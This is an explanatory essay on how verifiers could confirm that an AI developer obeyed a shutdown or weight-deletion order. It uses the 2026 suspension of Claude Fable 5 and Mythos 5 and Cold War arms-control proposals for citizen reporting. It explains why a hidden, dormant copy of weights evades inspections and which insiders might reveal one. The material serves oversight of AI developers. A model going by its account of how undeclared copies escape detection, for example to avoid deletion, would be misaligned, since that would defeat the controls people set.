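# Insider Reports as Evidence That an AI Shutdown Order Was Obeyed

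## What a shutdown order requires and why witnesses are needed

A shutdown order is a binding instruction to stop running or training an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A government, a court or a treaty body might issue one because the system has done harm, or because states have agreed to limits on what anyone may build. Some shutdown orders would also include a deletion order, which requires the developer to destroy every copy of the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

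A verifier then has to judge whether the developer obeyed. It can send requests to the service, read power meters, walk through data centres and examine disks. These checks cannot show that no copy of the weights survives anywhere, and one surviving copy is enough to bring the system back. To narrow this gap, the verifier can turn to employees who report a violation, staff who answer an inspector's questions, and company officers who swear that the deletion took place.

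What the developer has to prove depends on the order. There are up to four claims, and they call for different evidence:

- The service is off: customers can no longer use the system.
- Training has stopped: no chips are still working to improve the model.
- The declared copies are gone: the developer has erased the weights from every place on the list that it gave the verifier.
- No undeclared copy exists: nobody, inside the company or outside it, still has the weights somewhere that is missing from the list.

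An order to suspend a service requires proof only that the service is off, while a full deletion order requires the developer to account for every item on the list.

Legislators have begun to separate some of these acts. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill Representative Ted Lieu drafted in July 2026, would require large developers to keep the technical means to stop inference (running a trained model to produce output), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a grave incident, such as one in which a system's unintended conduct kills ten or more people. The developer would then have to confirm that it had complied, and the Secretary would have to check the confirmation "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". The Secretary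 could also take testimony under oath. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The same bill would require the developer to preserve the weights. This is sensible, since investigators may want to study the model and the order may turn out to be a mistake. But it leaves at least one complete copy, and anyone with access to that copy can make another.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

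In June 2026 the US government came close to issuing a shutdown order of this kind. On June 9, the developer Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, Anthropic would need a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

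Strictly speaking, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement and did not order a shutdown. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the letter as an "is informed" notice, a confidential document in which the department tells one company that it now needs permission to export something. The essay also questions whether letting a foreigner send prompts to a model counts as an export. Anthropic switched off both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to tell a user's nationality in real time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that it was complying, that it disagreed with the decision, and that its other models would stay available.

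The department was slower to explain itself. A spokesperson at first declined to comment on the letter. On June 18, four members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what his reasons were, which criteria would lead the department to lift the requirement, and who would decide (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau administers export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

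Lutnick wrote again on June 26 to say that a licence would "no longer be required" for Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, which Lutnick confirmed in a public post (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1. The department kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

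Access was suspended and then restored. Neither Anthropic nor the department reported any deletion, and the weights plainly survived. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described how the company had used the eighteen days to train a better classifier (a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests) for Fable 5, and how government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards. The same model was back in service the day after publication.

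Outsiders could easily confirm that the public service had gone offline. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that within hours Claude's landing page listed the model as unavailable. The programmer Simon Willison logged one last successful request to Fable 5 and then a 404 error, the standard reply when nothing is found at a web address, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Vercel, which passes its customers' requests on to AI models, also suspended access. Any customer could have repeated Willison's test, and Anthropic could not have kept selling access to the general public without someone noticing.

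A 404 error shows only that a model is no longer available at a public address. The company's own staff may still be able to use it. This mattered because the directive also restricted staff access. Between June 12 and June 26, Anthropic could not lawfully let a foreign engineer work with Mythos 5 without a licence. Customers could not see whether one did, but the engineer's colleagues and whoever kept the access logs could. There is no sign that anyone broke the rule, but a verifier who wanted to be sure would have had to ask people inside the company. A verifier would also have had to ask them about training, which the directive did not forbid and customers could not have observed.

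### Why copying weights is easy

If the government had ordered deletion, the verifier's task would have been much harder, because weights are stored in ordinary computer files that can be copied. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes weights as the billions of numbers that allow anyone with enough computing power to run their own copy of a model. A copy works exactly as well as the original, and making one leaves the original unchanged. The computer may log the transfer, but the people best placed to copy the weights may also be able to edit the log.

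The files are large by household standards and small by the standards of a data centre. Each parameter (one of the numbers) takes up a fixed number of bits, and eight bits make a byte, so

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

The French company Mistral AI released Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, in December 2025 (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025). Its weights take up 675 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter and 1.35 terabytes at 16 bits. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters takes up 1.05 terabytes at 8 bits and 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits. Shops sell pocket-sized 4-terabyte drives, and one that writes a gigabyte per second could store the 8-bit version of the larger model in about 18 minutes. Developers can also compress weights below 8 bits, with some loss of quality.

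Running a model of that size takes specialised chips and a lot of electricity, but a stored copy fits in a drawer. A hidden copy is any copy that someone keeps undeclared after a deletion order. A dormant copy is a hidden copy that is stored but not run. It uses no chips and sends no traffic, and its owner can wait until the inspectors have left or suitable chips are cheaper.

Mistral AI published the weights of Large 3 for anyone to download, so a deletion order against that model would be futile. An order could work for models like Fable 5, which customers use over the internet without receiving the files. Rozenshtein writes that the weights of such a model never leave Anthropic's servers, but Amazon provides Anthropic with computing power, and Anthropic also offered Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A complete list of declared copies might therefore have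 to include machines and backups held by several firms, each with its own administrators.

### A claim about everywhere

Suppose the developer hands over its list and inspectors watch technicians wipe every machine on it. Secure-erasure protocols can test quite rigorously whether a known machine has overwritten its memory. The verifier then has good grounds to believe that the declared copies are gone.

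An inspector who examines every place the developer declared, even perfectly, learns almost nothing about undeclared copies of the model. The claim that no such copy exists is about every other place in the world that could hold a couple of terabytes, and the inspector has examined none of them.

The claim that no place outside D holds a copy is what philosophers call a universal negative. Some universal negatives, such as "there is no elephant in this room", are easy to prove because a search can cover every place. A search of every place outside D can never finish, and searching a large sample does not help much. If inspectors examine 99 of every 100 drives that a company owns, they have a 99 per cent chance of finding a copy that someone put on one of those drives at random. But people who hide things do not choose at random, and they may use a drive the company does not own, such as one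 in an engineer's flat.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division for AI treaties, separating checks that declared uses of computing power follow the rules from checks that there are no undeclared uses. It proposes six layers of verification. Three rely on hardware: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes (formal schemes that give people a channel and some protection for reporting violations), interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

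Baker and colleagues' scheme covers activity that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. This would include a large training run that continued in defiance of an order, although engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. The scheme does not cover a dormant copy, which produces no chip logs or power readings while it lies idle. Of the six layers, only those that work through personnel and intelligence have much chance of detecting such a copy, and Baker and colleagues are cautious about how well those perform. They rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as "unclear", because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. They have a similar doubt about interviews, which depend on whether accomplices can lie undetected.

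### What a witness can add

Verifiers can refute a universal negative with a single counterexample. A technician who saw a colleague copy the weights to a drive, and who knows that the drive is not on the list, can give inspectors a name, a date and a place. If they find the files there, the claim is false, even if thousands of other machines are clean. If the drive has moved, they can try to trace it from a known person and date, which is a far smaller task than searching the world.

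Even an insider's testimony has limits. Someone who saw the copying in May does not know whether the copy still exists in July, and the witness may be mistaken or lying out of spite. One witness can refute the claim that no undeclared copy exists, but no single witness can establish it, because an engineer who swears that she never saw a copy can speak only for the rooms and systems she had reason to look at.

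The relevant witnesses are insiders, meaning anyone who knows through their work where the weights are or whether the system is running. For Fable 5, they would include staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies, as well as contractors and suppliers. Checking compliance through reports from citizens and employees, rather than through instruments and inspectors, is called societal verification. Arms-control writers have worked on the idea since the 1950s.

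Since testimony rarely settles the matter, the verifier needs a way to weigh each piece of it. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the developer broke the order than if it obeyed. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless, because it is equally likely either way. A company's announcement that it is complying has a ratio close to 1, since both honest and dishonest companies would publish one.

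Suppose that, before hearing from anyone, a verifier thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer kept a hidden copy, which is odds of 1 to 9. The verifier estimates a 30 per cent chance that an insider would report a hidden copy within a year if there were one, and a 2 per cent chance of an equally credible false report if there were none. A report then has a likelihood ratio of 30 ÷ 2 = 15, which raises the odds to 15 to 9, or a probability of about 63 per cent. That is well short of proof but more than enough to justify a search.

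Suppose the year passes and nobody reports anything. The chance of silence was 70 per cent if there was a copy and 98 per cent if there was not, a ratio of about 0.71. The verifier's estimate therefore drops from 10 per cent to a little over 7. The size of the drop depends almost entirely on the 30 per cent chance that an insider with something to report will come forward.

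## Citizen reporting in arms control

Disarmament planners in the 1950s faced much the same difficulty as a verifier looking for a hidden copy of an AI. Governments were discussing bans on whole classes of weapons, but no inspectorate could search every building in which a large country might hide a workshop. Two Americans, Lewis Bohn and Seymour Melman, independently proposed that anyone who learned that the government or a neighbour was breaking the treaty should report it to an international authority. Melman called this "inspection by the people". *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) traces the idea to a 1946 essay by the physicist Leo Szilard.

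The idea was plausible because building weapons took so many people. Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, estimated that an attacker would need 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate a major country. Each cost about $2 million to build, and he priced an hour of labour, with overheads, at $5, so one missile represented 400,000 hours of work. At 2,000 hours a year that comes to 200 person-years, and the whole force would take

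200 to 400 missiles × 200 person-years = 40,000 to 80,000 person-years.

A government that wanted to hide this work would have to hide it at many sites at once, while inspectors could concentrate on a few. Melman called an inspection system workable if it made evasion extremely difficult, and he accepted that nobody could guarantee perfect compliance. That standard suits missiles better than AI model weights, because by his figures a country that hid three missiles would have gained little, while a developer that hides one copy of the weights has kept the entire system.

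### The Clark and Sohn clause

In *World Peace Through World Law*, first published in 1958, the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted a revised United Nations Charter with a UN Inspection Service to supervise disarmament. *Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993) reprinted the draft's two passages on citizen reporting. The first required anyone with information about a violation to "immediately report all such information" to the Inspection Service, and directed the General Assembly to make rules for rewarding informants and granting them and their families asylum. The second forbade nations to penalise a person or organisation, directly or indirectly, for supplying information.

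The duty to report was meant to change the informant's legal position. Most countries would have treated a message to a foreign body about secret weapons as espionage or treason. A worker who is legally required to report can tell her colleagues, and if necessary a judge, that she had no choice. The offer of asylum was a precaution in case the ban on penalties failed, since a government willing to build forbidden weapons might also be willing to punish whoever exposed them.

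Bohn went further and proposed that every participating government make it a crime under its own law to conceal a violation from the inspectors. Governments would also have to publicise that law, and failing to do so would count as a major violation of the treaty.

Barry Portnoy reassessed these proposals in *Arms Control Procedure* (1971), while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on nuclear missiles. He doubted that a legal duty to report violations would achieve much. A citizen would have a duty under treaty law to speak and orders from a ministry to keep quiet. Portnoy expected most people to do nothing, especially if changed circumstances seemed to justify the violation. He also found it hard to see how anyone could get a reward to an informant, or protect the informant's right to leave, if the government at home was hostile.

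Some politicians said they liked the idea. In September 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would agree to turn the whole population into an inspection force. Khrushchev answered that he was "ready to undersign such a proposal at any time". Portnoy, who quotes the exchange, thought a formal proposal was perhaps the only way to find out what governments would really accept.

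Interest in citizen reporting faded soon afterwards. Al-Sayed and colleagues attribute this to American worries about spying and to the surveillance aircraft and satellites that states were developing in secret. Once governments could photograph missile sites from above, they had less need for citizens' reports. Supporters revived the idea of a treaty clause in 2017, during the drafting of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They proposed a clause to establish and protect citizen reporting, but the negotiators did not agree to it.

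### Portnoy's four conditions

Portnoy's most useful contribution was to ask what would have to be true for citizen reporting to work. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung had drawn up a similar list in 1967. Portnoy's has four conditions:

1. Enough people are willing to report a violation.
2. They have an accessible and secure way to reach the authority.
3. They are likely to learn of a violation and to recognise it as one.
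4. The authority can find out whether a report is true.

All four conditions have to hold, so the chance of confirming a violation through a report is the product of their probabilities. Suppose that somebody who might speak knows about a hidden copy in 80 per cent of cases and is willing to report it in half of those, that 90 per cent of reports get through, and that the verifier can confirm 80 per cent of the reports it receives. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 29 per cent, close to the 30 per cent in the earlier example. If fear cuts willingness from 50 to 10 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 6 per cent, and even a perfect channel would barely raise it.

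Portnoy expected willingness to be the hardest condition to meet, and thought the best guarantee of it was a public that saw the agreement as good for the country and for themselves. He cites a study by R. D. Burns of arms agreements between 1919 and 1939, which found that states mostly kept the agreements they had negotiated and broke the ones that others had imposed on them. This makes his scheme harder to apply to a shutdown order, which a government imposes on a company. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June 2026 directive, and some of its staff may well have disagreed too. An employee who thinks an order is foolish has less reason to expose a colleague who evades it.

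Early writers proposed several ways for informants to reach the authority. Bohn suggested telephone offices throughout each country that could take anonymous calls despite wiretapping. Szilard, who also wanted large rewards, imagined an office where an informant could walk in with his family, make a statement and receive asylum. Galtung asked scientists to design a free radio transmitter for every household, tuned to the authority's wavelength. Portnoy thought governments would find all of these too intrusive and preferred the ordinary post, which the authority could test by sending letters of its own.

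How many people would know of a violation depended on its size. Portnoy compared two treaties. The first froze the American and Soviet arsenals at somewhat over 1,000 land-based and 500 submarine-based launchers each. To upset that balance, a country would have to build so many extra weapons that thousands of its citizens would know. The second abolished nuclear weapons altogether, and a small group of scientists and politicians could break it by assembling three or four suitcase-sized warheads.

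Even a large project might produce few witnesses who understood what they were seeing. Advocates often pointed out that the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War had more than 80,000 parts, so nobody could keep every potential informant out of the factories. Portnoy replied that someone who machines one of those parts might not know what it is for, particularly in a country that tells workers only what their jobs require. He proposed that the authority advertise in technical journals, describing the processes, machines and materials that would indicate forbidden work.

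His last condition was some form of screening for false reports. Honest people would make mistakes, and a government that planned to cheat could send the authority so many false alarms that it stopped reacting quickly. For the same reason, he wanted citizen reporting to begin as a supplement to other methods.

Portnoy did see one benefit that did not depend on anyone reporting. A government that had spent months telling its people to expose violations would find it harder to recruit them into one. Its officials would be confused about the real policy, and conspirators would have to worry about everyone they approached. A verifier could try to create the same effect inside an AI developer by requiring its managers to tell all staff, in writing, that the order is binding and that they should report any breach.

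Portnoy also identified a problem that resembles the search for weights more closely than most arms control problems do. Both superpowers were developing missiles that carried several independently aimed warheads. Satellites could count the missiles but not the warheads inside each one, and even an inspector on the ground had to stand within a few feet to count those. Neither country was likely to let foreigners that close. He hoped that reports from citizens might provide enough extra assurance for the two sides to ban these missiles. The useful reports would presumably have come from the technicians who assembled and serviced the missiles.

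### What people told pollsters

The early advocates tried to measure people's willingness to report violations. In 1958 the American Institute of Public Opinion and its foreign affiliates polled people in the United States, Britain, West Germany, Japan, France and India, and William Evan analysed the results in a chapter of Melman's book. The pollsters asked about disarmament and about inspection by the people, including whether citizens should have a duty to report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. They then asked respondents whether they themselves would report to the local office of a worldwide inspection organisation if they knew that "someone" in their country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons.

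Opinion in all six countries was decisively in favour of a duty to report. Rotblat reports that at least half of the respondents in every country said they would personally do so, while Portnoy describes a large majority in each. Men and women answered alike, but across the survey 84 per cent of scientists and engineers said they would report, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else.

This gap is encouraging, since scientists and engineers are the people most likely to know of a violation. But it is based on few interviews, because scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5 per cent of the samples. If the pollsters questioned 6,000 people, about 90 were scientists or engineers, and the margin of error on the 84 per cent would be roughly 8 points either way. A 15-point difference would still be larger than that. Any single country's sample would include too few scientists and engineers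 to show much.

Galtung reported that a similar survey in Norway in 1964 found overwhelming support for inspection by the people and willingness to take part in it. Nobody had comparable data for the Soviet Union. Portnoy saw no reason to think that Soviet citizens would be less willing, but he had no evidence that they would be as willing.

Portnoy objected mainly to the word "someone" in the 1958 poll. Respondents may have pictured a criminal gang or a foreign agent, and it is unclear how many thought of their own government or of a person acting on its authority. Reporting a gang to an inspector is ordinary good citizenship, but a person who reports their own government can go to prison. An engineer at an AI developer would have to report her employer or a colleague she sees every day, and the 1958 question did not cover anything like that.

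The respondents also risked nothing by answering, because the inspection organisation was imaginary and they had no secrets to reveal. All six countries were democracies. Rotblat thought the poll was worth repeating after the Cold War in a wider set of countries, including the former Soviet republics and countries that wanted nuclear weapons.

How far the stated figure exceeds the real one matters a great deal. Suppose three people know about a hidden copy and each decides independently whether to report it. If each has a 69 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.31³, or about 97 per cent. If the true figure is 5 per cent, the chance is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. In practice the three would not be a random sample, because whoever organised the copying would have chosen people who seemed loyal. A researcher whom Portnoy quotes made this point about secret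 weapons work. He thought idealistic scientists would be weak links in any large project unless fear of punishment held them back or the organisers had picked them for fanatical patriotism.

### What happened to Ossietzky and Vanunu

People who exposed secret weapons programmes could go to prison for it. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have an air force after the First World War. In March 1929 *Die Weltbühne*, a Berlin weekly edited by Carl von Ossietzky, published an article by Walter Kreiser about secret military aviation. In November 1931 Germany's supreme court convicted both men of betraying military secrets and sentenced each to eighteen months in prison. Kreiser left the country. Ossietzky began his sentence in May 1932 and was released in an amnesty that December.

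The Nazis arrested him again two months later and sent him to concentration camps. He was awarded the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 while in custody and died in 1938, still under guard. The Nazis had many reasons to hate him, so his death cannot be attributed to the article alone. But the courts of a democratic republic had sentenced him to eighteen months specifically for the article.

Clark and Sohn later tried to prevent trials like Ossietzky's. Germany had ratified the treaty, yet its courts protected the secrecy of work that broke it. Ossietzky also had no suitable body to report to, because the Allied inspectors had left Germany in 1927. Melman's 1958 collection included a chapter by E. J. Gumbel on German rearmament in this period, so the first advocates of citizen reporting had a thorough example of treaty evasion to draw on.

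Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear site near Dimona until 1985 and secretly took photographs inside it. *The Sunday Times* had specialists examine his account and published it in October 1986. By then Israeli agents had lured him from London to Rome and taken him to Israel by force. After a closed trial, a court convicted him of treason and espionage in 1988 and sentenced him to eighteen years in prison. He served the full term, more than eleven years of it in solitary confinement, and Israel restricted his movements after his release in 2004.

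Israel had not signed the treaty that bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, so Vanunu was not reporting a breach of it and no law obliged him to speak. Rotblat, writing while Vanunu was in prison, listed him among people whom states had punished for putting humanitarian needs above national law. Vanunu's case still shows how much one technician can reveal with evidence that experts can check. It also suggests that such people are rare, since many others worked at Dimona over the decades and none is known to have done the same.

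Two famous cases cannot show how often insiders report violations. People who kept quiet left no record, and neither did anyone who passed information privately to a foreign intelligence service. Many employees at Dimona may also have kept silent because they supported the programme, not because they were afraid. Still, the contrast with the poll is large. A verifier would be badly overconfident to assume that 84 per cent of technical staff would report a violation because that share told an interviewer they would.

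### Rotblat and the problem of zero

The end of the Cold War revived the idea. Joseph Rotblat took it up in 1992 and named it "societal verification". He was a physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project and later helped to found the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear weapons.

Rotblat argued for citizen reporting because he did not believe that instruments alone could ever verify nuclear disarmament reliably enough. For other kinds of arms, he wrote, governments generally accept verification that is 90 to 95 per cent effective. For nuclear weapons the error has to be close to zero, because a state that kept a handful of bombs after everyone else had disarmed could blackmail the world. The same reasoning applies to a deletion order.

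He kept most of the Clark and Sohn scheme, including the legal duty, but was doubtful about rewards. He also distinguished between members of the public who might come across something and scientists and engineers who could watch their own fields systematically. Professional bodies could keep a register of specialists and note when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing. They could also look for projects that recruited more young scientists than their stated purpose required, or that bought unusual amounts of equipment.

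Some of these signs would work for AI. A secret project to train a model after a ban would need experienced researchers, and their former colleagues might notice that several had stopped publishing at the same time. Colleagues would be less likely to notice someone who had only kept a copy of the weights, because that person could stay in the same job and publish as usual.

Rotblat took the stigma of informing seriously, observing that children do not tell on their siblings and that trade unionists ostracise members who report on the union. He hoped that people would come to feel more loyal to mankind than to their nation, and he thought the stigma would disappear once national and international law approved of reporting. That prediction seems too strong, because the groups in his own examples punish informers without any help from the law. He had more evidence for the modest claim that a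 few genuine reports are enough to start an investigation. This was also his answer to the objection that nobody would dare to speak in a dictatorship such as Iraq under Saddam Hussein.

### Phones, satellites and the revival after 2012

Researchers continued to study the subject in the following years. For example, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* included a chapter on societal verification. The idea attracted much more official attention from 2012, when Rose Gottemoeller, a senior arms-control official at the US State Department, began to promote it. She suggested that the motion sensors in thousands of tablet computers could together detect the tremor from an illegal nuclear test. She also raised the possibility of a "public verification challenge", in which a government would invite its own citizens to help prove that it was keeping its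 promises.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, developed the case for citizen reporting. *Societal Verification* (Hinderstein and Hartigan, 2012) described a 2009 contest in which a US defence research agency put up ten red balloons around the country and challenged teams to find them. The winning team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had used incentives to recruit nearly 5,400 people in about 36 hours. It found all ten balloons in 8 hours and 52 minutes. Hinderstein and Hartigan saw such methods as a supplement to inspections and satellites, and warned that analysts would struggle to handle the volume of data, deal with false information and find a signal early enough to act on it.

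Two years later, a Nuclear Threat Initiative working group redefined the concept. In *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), societal verification meant states using information that individuals and expert communities generate, such as social media posts and analyses of commercial satellite images. The group explicitly did not want to depend on "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies".

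The working group's reasons were largely legal. American law allows up to ten years in prison for wilfully passing national defence information to someone not entitled to it. Russia had widened its definition of treason in 2012 to include helping international organisations in ways that harm Russian security. A treaty could require states to protect informants, but the working group expected many people to distrust the promise and thought governments would insist on excluding anyone who disclosed classified information. That exclusion would leave most of the people who could know about a hidden warhead unprotected.

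Critics doubted that the new version would work. Bryan Lee, a nonproliferation researcher who also served in the working group, acknowledged in WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media* that volunteers searching satellite images had directed rescuers to within 1,000 feet of the bodies of two climbers in the Andes. But he argued that messages on social networks are not anonymous and that governments control the gateways to the internet. Misinformation is common, and supporters of a weapons programme can organise online as easily as its opponents. He concluded that the tools would help experts far more than amateurs.

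*The potential and pitfalls of societal verification* (Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim), a debate in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* among contributors from Malaysia, India and Egypt, includes doubts about whether the public would want to take part. Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan argued that many people in developing countries see arms control as an instrument of Western domination, and that encouraging them to collect evidence might be irresponsible where the authorities would treat them as traitors. Jamal Khaer Ibrahim was more hopeful about professionals. Malaysia had passed a strict export-control law in 2010, partly because of an investigation into a local engineering firm's alleged role in making parts for Libya's uranium programme. Engineers in such firms could face heavy penalties, so they had reason to watch for suspicious orders whatever they thought of disarmament.

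Al-Sayed and colleagues made a different criticism, that the groups now analysing satellite images are mostly in a few Western countries and tend to look at states that Western governments already suspect. Rotblat had wanted citizens to hold their own governments to account. An analyst in Washington who studies a building in Iran is monitoring a foreign government, and can do so without learning anything from the people inside the building.

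### Why the crowd cannot find a file

The methods used in the revival of citizen reporting all depend on something an outsider can detect, such as a balloon visible from the street, the tremor from a nuclear test, or a new factory in a satellite photograph. Builders, neighbours and power company employees might also notice and report an undeclared data centre, because it needs land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Public reporting therefore has some use against a developer that secretly continues to train or run a large model.

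A dormant copy gives outsiders nothing to photograph or measure. Even someone who lives with the person hiding the copy, and finds the drive it is stored on, has no reason to think the drive matters. That person therefore doesn't meet Portnoy's condition that a witness must recognise a violation.

Portnoy had expected citizen reporting to work best during research and production, which need skilled workforces at known centres. He conceded that a small group might test or deploy weapons unseen in a remote place. Training a frontier model also needs a skilled workforce at a known centre, but copying one does not. On Melman's figures, a secret missile force would have occupied tens of thousands of people for a year, whereas one person with the right access can copy a model's weights in minutes and may be the only person who knows.

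Any other witness probably learned of the copying at work. An administrator may have approved an unusual transfer or seen it in a log, a contractor may have noticed that a backup was missing from the declared list, and a colleague may have heard about it over lunch. After a deletion order, a verifier most needs to reach these members of the public.

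## Working out who would know about a hidden copy

A verifier can work out whom to question by starting from a particular violation and asking whose job would bring them into contact with it. This is better than starting from the developer's staff directory, because most of the people in it know nothing about where the weights are stored, and some of the people who do know work for other companies.

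For AI treaties, Baker and colleagues made a table that matches types of violation with the employees who would have information about them. Suppose a company secretly trains a model in a data centre that the verifier already knows about. The researchers and engineers on the project would know, and so would the managers who ordered it and the staff who run the machines. If the company built a secret data centre instead, the people who knew would also include construction workers, guards, suppliers of chips and electricity, and staff in the finance, procurement and legal departments.

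These examples fit a developer that goes on training after a shutdown order. Someone who only runs or stores a copy of the finished model involves fewer people. Extending the table to these cases gives the verifier a first list of people to look for and of what each might have noticed:

| Who | Training continues | Someone runs a copy | Someone stores a copy without running it |
|---|---|---|---|
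| Researchers and engineers | They do the work, or see colleagues and computing time go to a project that nobody will explain | They use or maintain the model, or learn that a colleague does | Nothing, unless the person who made the copy asks for help or mentions it |
| Storage and security engineers | Frequent saving of new versions of the weights | Requests to load weights that should no longer exist | One approval or one large transfer, or a backup missing from the declared list |
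| Data-centre staff | Thousands of busy chips, with the heat and repairs that go with them | A few busy servers that should be idle | Nothing, unless they handle the disk |
| Cloud partners | A very large reservation of chips | A customer account that keeps using chips after the order | A storage account that nobody has closed |
| Finance and procurement | Large bills for chips and electricity | A modest bill for computing | Probably nothing, since a few terabytes cost little to store |
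| Executives | They ordered or approved the project | They may have ordered it, or may not know | They may have ordered it, or may not know |

A person who works near a secret training run sees signs of it for months and has many chances to become curious, while a storage engineer who approved a transfer saw a single event that probably looked routine. The engineer can still be useful because, as Baker and colleagues point out, an employee who is unaware of any violation may know something that contradicts the developer's declarations. For example, the engineer might remember a backup in a city that isn't on the developer's list.

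Someone could have copied the weights at any point after the developer first saved them, perhaps a year before the order, so the verifier's list also has to include people who have since changed jobs or left.

### Who can reach the weights

When a verifier is looking for a stored copy, the people who matter most are those who could have made one. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives some idea of who they are by defining "sophisticated insiders" as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Despite the name, they need no special skill. Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were not designed to stop these insiders or the most capable state hackers. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's next report, both groups were still out of scope in August,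 and Anthropic believed that no frontier developer could yet defend against them.

If the developer does not claim it could have stopped these employees from copying the weights, the verifier should put them at the top of its list of possible culprits and possible witnesses.

Anthropic's controls also help identify who might have noticed a hidden copy. A second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights. The company limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which makes a transfer of several terabytes slower and easier to detect, and it collects its security logs in one place. Two people should therefore know about an ordinary request, and security staff should be able to look up a record of it. But the approver may remember granting access for a routine job without knowing whether a copy was left behind.

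Anthropic still listed two-party approval among its controls in August. However, it had redacted part of its description of that control in February, and rud.is reports that the August version redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. If some employees can bypass the approval rule, the verifier needs to know who they are, so it should insist on reading the unredacted text.

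Anthropic's account of these controls omits the number of people with access, and no leading developer appears to publish that figure. Those people are probably a small fraction of the workforce. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, pointed out in a study of protecting weights that most uses of a model do not require unrestricted read access to its full weights. An engineer can send prompts to a model all day without being able to download it. Many more people need to know the architecture, or design, which an engineer can remember.

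Some witnesses work at the cloud companies that host the developer's models. A technician there may have physical access to the machines without permission to read the weights, but could still notice a server that the developer had failed to declare.

In February, Anthropic also supplied versions of Claude for national security work on Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds. Users need a government security clearance, and Anthropic did not monitor their use. If a shutdown order covered these versions too, a verifier without clearances might be unable to interview the people who would know whether the versions were still running, and Anthropic's own staff might not know either.

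Interviewing everyone is impractical, since Baker and colleagues put Amazon's cloud division at around 100,000 employees. The verifier therefore has to rely partly on the companies to name the relevant people, and a dishonest company could leave some out. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the company's list with publications and social media, testing whether each person has the knowledge their job requires, and checking whether the number of people in each role is normal. They add that if the company sends impostors or an incomplete group, any member could expose the deception.

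These checks should work better for researchers than for storage administrators, who rarely publish. For administrators, the verifier would do better to compare the list with old access logs, payroll records and organisation charts.

### What contributor counts measure

Baker and colleagues illustrate the size of large AI projects by counting the contributors named in developers' papers about their models. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287, Meta's paper on Llama 3 listed 529, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini listed 1,254. These counts are dated, since the models are from 2023 and 2024, and the companies did not all count in the same way. OpenAI described 85 of its contributors, or about 30 per cent, as "core", compared with 42 per cent at Meta and 57 per cent at Google DeepMind. The gap probably reflects different definitions of "core" more than different ways of working.

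The counts are still useful evidence about continued training. Hundreds of people worked on each model closely enough to be named on its paper, and a secret successor built the same way might have needed a similar number. The true number of witnesses would have been higher, because the lists probably leave out data-centre workers, suppliers and product staff. OpenAI's list also leaves out the Microsoft employees who supported the training.

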